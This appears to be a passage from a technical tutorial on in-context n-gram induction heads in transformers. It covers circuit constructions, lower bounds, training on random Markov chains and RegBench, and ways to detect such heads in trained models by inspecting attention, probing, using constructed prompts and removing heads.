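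A larger scale can't help once rounding has erased the difference. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 0.99967 rounds to exactly 1, so a head that stored its cosines this way could not separate the two contexts at $k=4$. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that on the order of $\log T + k$ bits per parameter should suffice for a prompt of $T$ tokens, though their proof does not bound the rounding error. If the number of coordinates is fixed, some growth with $k$ is unavoidable, because there are $S^k$ contexts to tell apart and each coordinate has to carry more information.

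These near misses differ only in the newest token. Contexts that differ in the oldest token are much easier to separate, as the 0.1 for `c b` shows. A packed head with too low a scale therefore smooths in an unusual way. It gives more weight to earlier contexts that agree on older tokens, whereas a classical n-gram model drops the oldest token first. Giving the newest token the largest weight would reverse this in the three-layer circuit, but it would not work in the most compact version, which relies on the oldest token having the largest weight.

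### Two attention layers

Since $u$ and $v$ don't depend on each other, two heads in the same layer can compute them in parallel, and the n-gram head moves to the second layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote et al., NeurIPS 2025) proves this. If the n-gram head normalises its own queries and keys, this version needs no feed-forward layers. Without them, it has no marker for full windows, so a few early positions can count as false matches. These matter less as true matches accumulate.

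Their main result also removes the second head. The remaining first-layer head computes $v_n$, and the feed-forward layers compute $u_n$ from $v_n$. This is like shifting a number in base 3, where you multiply by 3, drop the leading digit and add a new last digit.

$$u_n = e_{x_n} + 3v_n - 3^k e_{x_{n-k}}$$

The current token $x_n$ is already in the stream. The difficulty is the oldest token, $x_{n-k}$, which is available only as part of the sum $v_n$. The feed-forward layers extract it like this:

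1. Subtract $(3^{k-1}-1)/2$ from every coordinate of $v_n$. This is the most that all the newer tokens together can contribute to one coordinate, while the oldest token alone contributes $3^{k-1}$.
2. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Only the oldest token's coordinate is still positive.
3. Normalise. The surviving coordinate becomes 1, whatever its size was, and the result is $e_{x_{n-k}}$.

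A linear map then computes $u_n$, and further normalisation prepares $u_n$ and $v_n$ for the comparison.

At position 14 of the running example, the two preceding tokens are `c` and `a`, so $v_n$ has a 3 for `c` and a 1 for `a`. Subtracting 1 leaves 2 for `c`, 0 for `a` and −1 for the others. The ReLU and the normalisation then leave only `c`, with a value of 1. Tripling $v_n$ gives 9 for `c` and 3 for `a`. The map removes the 9 and adds 1 for the current token `b`, which leaves 3 for `a` and 1 for `b`, as required.

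In this example `a` lands exactly on zero, so a small error in the attention weights could push it above zero. Subtracting $(3^k-1)/4$ (2 here) instead puts the threshold halfway between the two cases, which leaves a margin for error on both sides.

"Two layers" here means two attention layers. The construction has three feed-forward layers between them, or two if the n-gram head normalises its queries and keys. An ordinary transformer has one feed-forward layer after each attention layer, so the theorem doesn't establish that a standard two-layer model can implement this circuit.

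| Circuit | Attention layers | Heads | Stream width | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 2 | $k$, then 1 | $(k+2)S+k+1$ | no |
| Doubling | $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil+1$ | 1 per layer | at most $2k(S+1)+S$ | no |
| Packed, one head per window | 3 | 1 per layer | $6S+3$ | yes |
| Packed, side by side | 2 | 2, then 1 | $6S+3$ | yes |
| Packed, second window rebuilt | 2 | 1 per layer | $6S+3$ | yes |

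The parameter formulas in *What One Cannot, Two Can* give 11,421 parameters for the running example with three single-head layers and 7,047 with two. The disentangled parallel circuit of Nichani and colleagues has 3,816 parameters at $k=2$ and 9,648 at $k=4$, while the packed circuits are the same size at both values of $k$.

### What one layer can't do

A single attention layer cannot do even an order-1 match unless it is very large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer model with $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can do the task on prompts of $n$ tokens only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and about $\log n$ bits of precision.

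The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If only Alice can send a message, it has to be as long as the list. The model's prompt contains Alice's bits, each preceded by a marker that Bob chooses. He puts `?` before the bit he wants and `0` before the others. The prompt ends with another `?`, so an induction head outputs the bit he wants.

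In a one-layer model, the final query depends only on `?` and its position. Alice can therefore compute her tokens' share of each head's weighted average without seeing Bob's markers. She sends Bob these shares, which takes about $hmp$ bits, and he completes the calculation. If $hmp$ were much smaller than the size of the list, her message would be too short to carry the information Bob needs.

The task here is to copy from the most recent occurrence, but `?` occurs only once before the end, so the bound also holds for a head that averages over all occurrences.

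The argument fails with a second layer, because a previous-token head mixes Bob's markers into the keys at Alice's positions. More generally, *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that a small two-layer transformer can check whether two halves of a string are identical. Two people who each hold one half can't do that with a short exchange, so lower bounds for two layers probably need a different technique.

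For longer matches, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a one-layer model with $H$ heads, width $d$ and $p$ bits must satisfy

$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/3$$

if its error is to stay below $1/(3T)$. They state this for the "conditional 3-gram", but the context in the proof has two tokens, which makes it an order-2 match. The bound is weaker in practice than it looks. With 16-bit numbers and a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it requires $2H+d$ to be at least 2,084, and large language models are wider than that. As *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out, bounds of this type count several resources together, so they can't show that a given number of heads fails whatever the width and precision.

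One layer is enough when the statistics are in the weights instead of the prompt. Svete and Cotterell prove that one layer with one head can reproduce any n-gram language model exactly. The head packs the last $k$ tokens into one vector, and a feed-forward network with $k$ layers unpacks them and looks up the stored probabilities. This is consistent with the bounds above because the model doesn't have to search the prompt. But the proof assumes hard attention and position encodings whose number of bits grows in proportion to the length of the text. The final vector also needs one coordinate for each of the $S^k$ contexts.

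### What attention can't do without normalisation

The other lower bounds concern attention-only models, which have neither feed-forward layers nor normalisation. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that in every layer but the last, attention depends only on position and never on the tokens. If layer $\ell$ has $H_\ell$ heads and

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) \le k-2$$

then the last layer cannot be an induction head of order $k$. A two-layer model therefore needs at least $k-2$ heads in its first layer, and a model with one head per layer needs more than $1+\log_2(k-2)$ layers. For $k \ge 3$, the parallel circuit is at most two heads above this limit and the doubling circuit at most one layer.

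When attention depends only on position, the stream is a fixed linear function of the tokens. A layer with one head can at most double the number of independent combinations of tokens in the stream. To give its highest score only to exact matches, the last layer has to compare almost $k$ such combinations.

The packed circuits also attend by position alone in their early layers, yet they work with one or two heads for any $k$. They get past the limit because normalisation makes the score a non-linear function of the tokens.

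The bound applies only to the attention pattern, so a model might still compute the conditional k-gram estimator in some other way. Its assumption about attention is also only roughly true of trained models. In attention-only models trained on order-1 chains, the first layer attended almost entirely to the previous token regardless of the sequence. On chains of order 2 and 3, some heads' attention varied with the tokens. Rajaraman and colleagues attribute this variation to unfinished training.

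### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All the circuits in this section show only that a suitable setting of the weights exists, and gradient descent may never reach it. Svete and Cotterell do not claim that models in practice use the mechanisms in their proofs.

Some evidence from training supports the packed window. Ekbote and colleagues trained a model with two single-head layers on order-3 chains. In the first layer, attention increased from one position back to three positions back and then dropped to zero, as the construction requires. However, an attention map can't show whether the feed-forward layers extract the oldest token and rebuild the shifted window, the step that replaces the second head.

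Their proof that gradient descent finds the circuit covers only order 1. It assumes that training changes only the first layer's position scores and the second layer's attention scale, and that the feed-forward layers already produce the right vector.

The precision required is another reason for caution. Three-layer models with one head per layer have come close to the best possible loss on order-8 chains, even though exact packing would need a scale of about 99 million to separate the closest contexts. These models may confuse a few contexts without raising the loss much, or they may use a mechanism that none of these proofs describes.

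## Train a model until the heads form

Gradient descent will find an n-gram circuit only if the training data can't be predicted well without the prompt's own statistics. The process that generates the data therefore has to change from one sequence to the next, so that the model can't store it in its weights. One option is to draw each sequence from a new random Markov chain of known order $k$. Another is RegBench, a benchmark of random artificial languages for which no single order is correct.

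### Random Markov chains

For order-$k$ chains over $S$ tokens, Edelman and colleagues generate each training sequence roughly as follows:

1. Draw a table of next-token probabilities with one row for each of the $S^k$ contexts. Each row comes independently from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw the first $k$ tokens.
3. Draw each later token from the row for the $k$ tokens before it. Discard the table when the sequence is complete.

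A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities, and its parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the lists are. With $\alpha = 1$, every list is equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ puts most of the probability on a few tokens, which makes the chain more predictable, and a large $\alpha$ makes all the tokens nearly equally likely. Edelman and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$, and Varre, Yüce and Flammarion use 0.5 in the main experiment of *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*.

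With this prior, the best possible prediction has a simple formula. If the current context has occurred $N$ times before, and token $s$ followed it $c_s$ times, the best estimate is

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{c_s + \alpha}{N + S\alpha}$$

In the running example, `a b` occurred three times before the end of the prompt, followed twice by `c` and once by `d`. With $\alpha = 1$ the best estimate is 3/7 for `c`, 2/7 for `d` and 1/7 each for `a` and `b`. A model that trains well on these chains should therefore end up near a smoothed version of the conditional k-gram estimator. (The formula is very slightly off if the first tokens come from the chain's long-run frequencies, as they do for Edelman and colleagues, because those tokens then carry a little information about the table.)

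The sequences must be long enough for contexts to recur. If all contexts are equally common, the last one in a sequence of $T$ tokens has occurred about $T/S^k$ times before. A predictor that knows the table improves on a uniform guess by some amount. With a two-token vocabulary and $\alpha = 1$, the best predictor that doesn't know the table gets 29% of that improvement when the context has occurred once before, 62% when it has occurred four times, and 80% when it has occurred ten times. An order-8 chain over two tokens has 256 contexts, so four occurrences of each take about 1,000 tokens.

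The main weakness of these data is that the rows are independent. What followed `c b` gives no information about what follows `a b`, so the best predictor for an order-2 chain ignores one-token matches. In ordinary text, contexts that share their last word often have similar continuations. Training on random chains doesn't reward a model for using shorter matches when it finds no long ones, so we could infer little about language models from its failure to do so.

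### RegBench

Akyürek and colleagues built RegBench from finite automata. A finite automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a symbol, and a walk along the arrows spells out a string. They construct the benchmark like this:

1. Choose between 4 and 12 states, and add a reject state for strings that break the rules.
2. Choose an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols from a shared set of 18.
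3. Give each state 1 to 4 outgoing arrows with different symbols, leading to different states and never back to the same one. All other symbols lead to the reject state.
4. Simplify the automaton by merging states that allow exactly the same continuations.
5. Give each of the $m$ permitted arrows out of a state a probability of $1/m$.
6. Walk the automaton to produce 10 to 20 strings of 1 to 50 symbols, and join them with a separator. This sequence is one problem, with about 382 symbols on average.
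7. Use separate sets of automata for training and testing.

The paper uses the label $S_0$ for both the reject state and the state where every string starts. A reimplementation needs two separate states.

Counting n-grams works well on RegBench because the last few symbols often reveal the current state. But the same recent symbols can lead to different states, and in some automata no fixed number of symbols is enough to tell them apart. A model could also try to reconstruct the states. Testing on RegBench can show which strategy a model uses, whereas on a Markov chain the two strategies coincide because the last $k$ tokens are the state.

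However, Akyürek and colleagues know of no efficient general way to compute the best possible prediction on RegBench, so we can't tell how far a model is from the optimum. The equal probabilities in step 5 also complicate comparing a model with n-gram counting. If `c` has followed a state twice and `d` once, the true probabilities are more likely to be 1/2 and 1/2 than 2/3 and 1/3. Unlike a plain n-gram count, a trained model can learn this regularity from other automata.

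RegBench has two scores. Accuracy is the share of positions where the model's top prediction is a permitted symbol, and total variation distance compares the model's whole distribution with the true one. If four symbols are permitted and equally likely, a model that gives one of them a probability of 1 has perfect accuracy at that position but a distance of 0.75, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model has learned the probabilities.

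### Baselines to compute first

Before training on order-$k$ chains, compute the loss of the smoothed estimator at every order from 0 to $k$. The order-0 estimator uses only how often each token has appeared in the prompt. Smoothing is necessary because the loss is infinite if the estimator gives zero probability to even one token that occurs.

For order-1 chains over two tokens with $\alpha = 1$ and a very long prompt, the loss is 0.693 nats for a uniform guess, 0.564 for the order-0 rule and 0.5 for the order-1 rule. The order-0 rule thus gets two thirds of the possible improvement without any induction head. The baselines are closer together at shorter lengths, and when two of them nearly coincide, you can't tell from the loss which rule a model is using. With a vocabulary of more than three tokens, Edelman and colleagues had to lengthen their sequences from 100 to 200 tokens to see the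 order-0 stage.

The baselines should use the same test sequences and positions as the model. A loss averaged over the whole sequence includes early positions where even the best predictor has almost no context, so it isn't comparable with a loss at the last position. Comparing predictions with the true probabilities in the table also helps, because it removes the noise from sampling the next token.

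Akyürek and colleagues' baselines on RegBench are n-gram models that fall back to shorter contexts and the Baum–Welch algorithm, which tries to infer the automaton from the prompt. Both use only the current problem, whereas a trained model has also learned what kinds of automata are typical, so it can beat both baselines while still relying on n-gram counts.

### Learning in stages

The training itself is ordinary next-token prediction. These published set-ups are reasonable starting points:

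| | Edelman and colleagues, order-2 run | Varre and colleagues, main run | Rajaraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | attention-only, 3 heads per layer | simplified two-layer, 2 heads then 1 | GPT-2 style, with MLPs and normalisation |
| Order | 2 | 2 | up to 8 |
| Vocabulary | not stated (2 or 3 in most runs) | 5 | 2 |
| Sequence length | 200 | 32 | 32 to 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001, decaying |
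| Training steps | not stated | 16,384 | up to 25,000 |

In the order-2 run by Edelman and colleagues, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly between them. To find out what the model was computing on each flat stretch, they measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those of each baseline. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same. The model went through four stages. After the first, its predictions resembled those of the order-0 baseline, then order 1, then order 2 (unigram, bigram and trigram in their terms). It finished close to the best possible loss. Comparing predictions gives stronger evidence than comparing losses, because two different rules can have the same loss.

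They also trained ten models on order-1 chains from different random seeds. All of them went through the same stages, but the drops came at different times.

Varre and colleagues looked at the attention during these stages in their order-2 model. At first, both first-layer heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. Then one of them switched to the token two positions back, and the loss dropped to the order-2 level.

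In all five seeds that Varre and colleagues examined, the model attended one token back before it attended two back. With independent rows, the older token is as informative as the newer one, so the data don't explain this order. Varre and colleagues suggest that the circuit explains it. The last position already holds its own token, so an order-1 match only requires copying the preceding token into each earlier position. To match on the older token alone, the model would also have to copy a token into the last position.

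When Varre and colleagues added MLP layers, the model skipped the order-1 stage. They saw only one intermediate plateau, at order 0, after which a single head started to attend to both preceding tokens at once, much like the fixed-window heads in the previous section.

Edelman and colleagues studied the order-0 plateau in more detail, using a simplified model with one matrix for the second layer's comparison and one number per offset for the first layer's attention. At the start of training, the gradient already pushes the comparison matrix towards matching identical tokens, but it gives the first layer no useful information about which offset to pick until the second layer has begun to match. This would explain why the previous-token head forms late and then quickly.

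Just before the head forms, attention rises at offsets 1, 3 and 5, even though only offset 1 is useful. A two-token chain where each token repeats with probability $a$ shows why. Tokens $d$ positions apart have a correlation of $(2a-1)^d$, and the early gain from attending $d$ positions back depends on the average of $(2a-1)^{d+1}$ over all chains. For even $d$ the average is zero, because chains that tend to repeat cancel out chains that tend to alternate. For $d = 1$, 3 and 5 it is 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. Edelman and colleagues saw the same pattern in real two-layer transformers shortly before the final drop in the loss.

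Learning the order-0 rule first seems to delay learning the order-1 rule rather than help it. Edelman and colleagues trained some models on chains in which both tokens are about equally common in the long run, so counting single tokens helps little. These models learned faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

### Why the gradient almost vanishes

Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus by showing that lower-order solutions are near-stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero although the loss is not at its minimum. They start from a formula for the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to any weight $\theta$:

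$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \big(p_\theta(s) - p(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(s)$ is the model's probability for token $s$, and $p(s)$ is the true probability given the full context. The first factor is the model's error, and the second is how much the prediction changes with the weight. The gradient can be zero even when the errors are large, as long as the products of the two factors average to zero.

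Suppose that in an order-2 chain, `b` follows `a` and `c` equally often, and the next token is `d` with probability 0.9 after `a b` but 0.3 after `c b`. A model that matches only `b` gives `d` a probability of 0.6 in both cases, with errors of −0.3 and +0.3. If a weight affects both predictions in the same way, the two errors contribute opposite gradients that cancel. Only a weight that affects the two predictions differently would get a useful gradient.

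At an order-1 solution, the gradient is close to zero for almost every weight. Varre and colleagues construct such a solution, in which the second copying head writes nothing and the second layer doesn't read the block that head would write to. Changing what the head writes has no effect because the second layer doesn't read it, and changing how the second layer reads the block has no effect because the block is empty, so the model would have to change both at once. The working parts of the circuit treat `a b` and `c b` the same. The second layer attends only to positions that follow a `b`, and since a softmax weight near zero hardly responds to small changes in the scores, the other positions contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

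In the trained model, both heads copied the previous token, so neither was switched off. Varre and colleagues argue from symmetry that this arrangement is also near-stationary.

Their theorem covers a two-layer model without MLPs or normalisation. The token vectors are orthogonal, first-layer attention depends only on position, and the second layer has one head with a fixed value matrix. It also concerns the average loss over all possible sequences, not over a finite batch. For the solution that matches the last $m$ tokens, they bound the size of the gradient by terms of the order of

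$$\sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_m - \hat p_m \rVert^2 + T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}$$

where $c$ sets how sharp the attention is, $p_m$ is the true distribution given the last $m$ tokens and $\hat p_m$ is the estimate from counts. The first term comes from counting errors in a finite prompt and the second from imperfect attention. Both vanish as $T$ and $c$ grow, if $c$ grows at a suitable rate.

The paper states that the counting error shrinks exponentially with the prompt length, but its proof shows only that the estimate converges. The squared error of an observed frequency normally shrinks much more slowly, like $1/T$. The gradient still vanishes in the limit, for example with $c = 2\log T$, but at realistic lengths a plateau probably has a gentle slope. That fits the experiments, where models trained on sequences of only 32 tokens left their plateaus.

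The theorem describes points where training would slow down if it reached them, but it doesn't show that training reaches them or how long it stays. The evidence that training does reach them is empirical. In an order-3 run, the loss flattened out near the losses of the lower-order estimators, and the gradient stayed small on these plateaus and spiked at the jumps. Near-stationarity also can't explain the order of the stages. Varre and colleagues use a modified construction for fixed-length prompts to argue that matching only the token two back is near-stationary as well, but none of their five seeds stopped there first.

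### Stuck models and short runs

If Edelman and colleagues had stopped training their three-head model on its second plateau, it would have seemed able to match only one token. Any negative result from a short run could likewise be due to too little training. Their models with a single head per layer never got past the order-1 level on order-2 chains, but they don't report how long they trained these models, so longer training may have changed the result.

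Rajaraman and colleagues tested that limit. Their models with two layers and one head per layer learned chains of order 4, and those with three layers learned chains of order 8, the highest order tried. These results are averages over three runs for each order. Rajaraman and colleagues stress that the models have to train for long enough.

The difference can't be attributed to longer training alone, because the architectures also differed. The single-head models of Edelman and colleagues were attention-only, while those of Rajaraman and colleagues had MLPs and layer normalisation, which allow a head to pack several tokens into one vector. Rajaraman and colleagues credit these non-linear parts. For a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer, the lower bound in the previous section rules out only order 4 and above, so the models that got stuck at order 2 may have lacked capacity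 or may have been on a plateau. Longer training alone would probably not have produced the order-4 result, because the bound does apply to attention-only models at that order.

### Telling a plateau from a limit

A loss that settles at the level of a lower-order baseline shows what the model has learned so far, but it fits both explanations. A small gradient doesn't separate them either, since the gradient is also small when a model has reached the best solution it can represent.

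The check that takes the least compute is to train the same architecture from several seeds. Plateaus end at different times in different runs, and if even one run leaves its plateau, the architecture has enough capacity. The learning rate should stay constant during these runs, or decay over a much longer schedule. A schedule that brings the rate close to zero will flatten any loss curve and keep a model on a plateau it was about to leave.

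Besides the average loss, it helps to track the model's predictions at just the test positions where the order-1 and order-2 baselines disagree most. A slow drift towards the order-2 baseline suggests that the model is still learning, as does a spike in the gradient or a first-layer head starting to shift its attention to a new offset.

If nothing improves, a useful test is to train the model for several times as long as a larger model needs on the same data. The larger model confirms that the data and the optimiser work. In a similar test, Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer models on order-1 chains for eight times the usual length. The models still did no better than order 0, with or without MLPs and with either of two kinds of position encoding. Akyürek and colleagues found that no architecture did well on RegBench with a single layer. One-layer transformers have also been proven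 to need a size that grows with the prompt, so limited capacity is by far a more likely explanation than too little training.

Without such a proof, a long run's failure is ambiguous. A more direct test is to set the weights by hand to one of the circuits from the previous two sections, adapted to the architecture, and continue training from there. If the loss starts below the plateau and stays there, the architecture can represent the better solution, and the original run hadn't reached it. If the loss climbs back up, the test is inconclusive, because the hand-set weights may have been too imprecise or the learning rate too high.

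## Find the heads in a trained model

Finding n-gram heads takes four kinds of evidence: attention maps, probes of the hidden states, prompts built to separate rival explanations, and interventions on the heads themselves. Akyürek and colleagues collected the first two from a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, trained on 2,500 RegBench problems. Eight heads are few enough to look at every map, but in a larger model the heads must first be scored to choose which ones to examine. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), for example, sorts 192 heads by how much they attend to the previous token, to tokens that followed an earlier match, to the start token and to a five-token window.

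### Inspect the attention

An attention map is a grid with one row for each attending position and one column for each position it can attend to. A previous-token head produces a stripe just below the diagonal for any prompt, while a matching head produces scattered bright cells that move when the tokens change.

In the RegBench model, the attention maps show the stripe for the heads in layers 2 and 3 and the scattered cells for the head in layer 5. Akyürek and colleagues show the maps for positions 50 to 80 of one test problem and label each symbol with the automaton's current state. The last two symbols are `n h`, and the layer 5 head attends to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of `n h`.

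On the map, attention goes to symbols that followed the pair `nh`. An ordinary induction head would also attend to symbols that followed an `h` not preceded by `n`. A head that tracked the automaton would instead attend to symbols produced from the current state.

This is a judgement by eye on about thirty positions, so it's worth repeating over many problems. For heads that attend by position, you can average the attention maps. Rajaraman and colleagues averaged first-layer attention over 100 sequences of 128 tokens. The same average would blur a matching head, because its targets fall in different places each time. D'Angelo and colleagues instead group positions by their match mask, the set of offsets at which the context before a position agrees with the end of the prompt. At order 2 there are four masks: both tokens agree, only the last one does, only the older one does, or neither does.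 You can then average the attention within each mask over any number of prompts.

On RegBench, you can further split the exact matches into those produced from the current state and those produced from another state. If the head attends more to the first group, it is using some information about the state as well as the pair.

Attention maps also can't show what a head copies. In the serial circuit, the layer 3 head gives each position the token from two positions earlier. If it copied the preceding token a second time instead, its stripe would look the same.

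### Probe the hidden states

A probe is a small separate network that learns to predict a quantity from a model's hidden states while the model's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts the quantity well on new data, the hidden states contain information about it.

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes for four quantities. In the running example, `a b` was followed twice by `c` and once by `d`, so for a query about `c` after `a b` the targets would be:

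| Quantity | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2/3 | transformers clearly better at orders 1 and 2 |
| Raw count | 2 | no meaningful difference between transformers and other architectures |
| Presence | yes | transformers best, followed by RetNet and Mamba |
| State equivalence | whether two positions are in the same automaton state | transformers best |

RetNet is a transformer variant with a simplified, linear form of attention. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries the past in a fixed-size state. All the architectures encoded order-0 frequencies fairly well. Larger transformers generally did better than smaller ones at order 2. The results were similar for models trained on 40,000 problems.

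The first three probes take a hidden state and a query, made of the last $k$ symbols and one randomly chosen next symbol. The probe embeds the query, projects the hidden state to the same size, and passes both, along with their element-by-element product, through a two-layer network. For frequencies and counts, the queries include only sequences that have already occurred at least once, because the error measure divides by the true value. (The printed formula for frequency conditions on one symbol too many. The description of the training data has the right number.)

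The state probe takes the model's hidden states at two positions in the same problem and predicts whether the automaton is in the same state at both. It can't learn to name the state, because the labels are arbitrary and change from one automaton to the next. Half the training pairs share a state, so chance accuracy is 50%.

Raw counts are hard to decode because an n-gram head averages over its matches, and the average doesn't preserve how many there were. If `a b` had occurred thirty times and `c` had followed twenty times, the head's output would be the same as if `a b` had occurred three times and `c` had followed twice. The weak result on counts is therefore roughly what one would expect if these heads supply the statistics. Still, it would be surprising if the count were missing altogether, because good smoothing depends on it and a head can preserve some of it by also attending to a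 start token with a fixed score. The more matches there are, the less attention the start token gets.

The choice of metric may also play a part. The probes were trained to minimise squared error, which is dominated by large counts, but they are scored on relative error, which gives more weight to mistakes on small counts.

**Why states are decodable.** The attention in layer 5 doesn't follow the automaton's states, yet a probe on the model's hidden states can detect whether two positions share an automaton state. A model that only counted n-grams could still do well on this probe. Before simplification, a RegBench state has 2.5 incoming arrows on average, so two visits to the same state often end in the same symbol, and comparing last symbols alone should beat chance. Good next-symbol predictions also help, since states usually differ in which symbols they permit.

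It's also possible that other layers track the state to some extent. To find out, one could test the probe only on pairs of positions that have the same last two symbols, where half of the pairs contain two different states, and compare it with a second probe that receives the n-gram frequencies instead of the hidden states. If the first probe did no better, there would be no need to assume that the model tracks states.

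Akyürek and colleagues report only the best layer for each model. This gives deeper models more chances to score well, and it leaves out the comparison between layers, which would be the most informative. If the layer 5 head computes the order-2 frequencies, they should be hard to decode after layer 4 and much easier after layer 5.

An untrained network of the same shape is a useful control. Its attention is close to uniform, so its hidden states already contain a rough average of the prompt's tokens. A probe might read order-0 frequencies from that average. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it.

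### Build prompts that separate order from recency

The standard test for induction heads, on two copies of a run of $N$ random tokens, can't distinguish order 1 from order 2. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses runs of 1,000 tokens, a head's score is its average attention from a token in the second copy to whatever followed that token in the first:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=2}^{N} A_{N+t-1,\,t}$$

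If the $N$ tokens are all different, matching one token leads to the same position as matching two or ten. An ordinary induction head and an n-gram head can therefore both score close to 1.

A better prompt contains one position that matches two tokens and another that matches only one. Their distances from the end also have to vary, because a head that always picks the most recent match can look like an n-gram head. Four short prompts are enough:

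| Prompt | Order 1, all matches | Order 1, most recent match | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `e a b p f c b q g a b` | `p` and `q` equally | `q` | `p` |
| `e c b q f a b p g a b` | `p` and `q` equally | `p` | `p` |
| `e a b p f c b q g c b` | `p` and `q` equally | `q` | `q` |
| `e c b q f a b p g c b` | `p` and `q` equally | `p` | `q` |

The first and third prompts differ only in the second-to-last token, as do the second and fourth. If the head's attention moves from `p` to `q` when this token changes, the head is using it. In the second and third prompts, the order-2 match is also the most recent match, so these two prompts alone would not rule out a head that just attends to the most recent match.

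A few details matter in practice:

- The token before the final pair (`g`) must differ from the tokens before the earlier pairs, or the prompt would also contain an order-3 match.
- The symbols and the amount of filler should vary at random, so that a head can't score well by attending to a favourite symbol or a fixed distance.
- An eleven-symbol prompt is far shorter than the RegBench problems the model saw in training. It is safer to place the patterns inside longer problems, or to look for positions in the test set where they occur naturally.

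One more prompt can test whether the head averages over exact matches or picks the latest. It should contain `a b` twice before the end, with a different symbol after each occurrence.

### Score each order

Let $\lambda_j$ be the number of tokens before position $j$ that agree with the end of the prompt, counting backwards and stopping at the first disagreement. In the first prompt, $\lambda$ is 2 at `p`, 1 at `q` and 0 everywhere else. Let $\bar A_k$ be the head's average attention per position over all positions with $\lambda_j = k$. The matching score of order $k$ is then

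$$s_k = \ln\frac{\bar A_k}{\bar A_{k-1}}$$

The score $s_k$ measures how much more attention a position gets when one more token matches. A score of 0 means the same attention, 0.7 means twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. An ordinary induction head has a high $s_1$ and an $s_2$ near 0. The parallel circuit with $k=2$ and $\beta=5$ has $s_1 = s_2 = 5$ on these prompts, and its $s_3$ is 0 on prompts with longer matches. The order of a head is the largest $k$ for which $s_k$ is clearly above zero.

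Suppose a trained head attends to the first two prompts like this:

| Prompt | `p` | `q` | Each of the other nine | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (`q` is nearer) | 60% | 12% | 3.1% | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| Second (`p` is nearer) | 66% | 7% | 3.0% | 0.85 | 2.24 |

This head matches two tokens. Its average $s_2$ is 1.93, so matching the second token multiplies the attention by about seven. Recency lowers $s_2$ in the first prompt and raises it in the second, so averaging the two values cancels its effect. Half the difference between them, 0.32, measures the recency effect. Other things being equal, the nearer position gets about 1.4 times the attention of the farther one.

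The score compares positions with each other, so a head could have a high $s_2$ while giving nearly all its attention to a start token. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that about 60% of all attention in the language model Mistral-7B goes to such "sink" tokens. The averages should exclude them, and the total share of attention on matching positions is worth reporting next to the score. With sinks excluded, Oskin found that the pooled lift in attention rose from 1.72 for one matched token to 3.80 for two and 6.08 for three. In ordinary text, however, longer matches often come from passages that are also similar in other ways, which is a reason to use constructed prompts.

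The definition of $\lambda$ also counts a position where only the older token matches as a non-match. The match masks keep these positions separate. D'Angelo and colleagues trained models on chains in which contexts with the same last token tend to have similar continuations, and the matching head learned to weight the last token more heavily than the older one. On other data the weights could be equal, and $s_1$ would then look too low if the prompt contained many positions where only the older token matched.

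Small positive scores should be compared with those from an untrained network. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) inserted the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained language model into the same model at its random initialisation. The highest order-1 matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, even though those heads had learned nothing.

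### Remove or alter the heads

Akyürek and colleagues offer evidence from attention maps, probes and comparisons of output distributions. None of these methods changes the model, and finding out whether the model uses the heads requires interfering with them.

If the RegBench model uses the serial circuit, its layer 3 head passes on what the layer 2 head wrote. Removing the layer 3 head should then take away only the information about the token two back, so the layer 5 head should behave like an ordinary induction head, with $s_2$ near 0 and $s_1$ still high. Removing the layer 2 head should end the matching altogether, because the layer 3 head would have nothing to pass on.

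*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on pretrained language models with synthetic prompts. Each prompt repeats a set of chunks in random order, and the chunks contain the same tokens in different orders, such as `a b c`, `b c a` and `c b a`. Matching `c` alone isn't enough to predict the next token, because `a` follows `c` in one chunk and `b` follows it in another.

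In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they removed one previous-token head and measured the effect on an induction head in the next layer. Over 84 random sequences, the induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but its accuracy at picking those from the right kind of chunk fell almost to chance, which was 33%. The serial circuit predicts this pattern when the head that carries older context is missing. Some other head must still have supplied the immediately preceding token.

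The result shows that the induction head used more than one token of context, but it doesn't establish that the head's order is 2. The removed head may have carried several older tokens, any of which could have helped identify the chunk.

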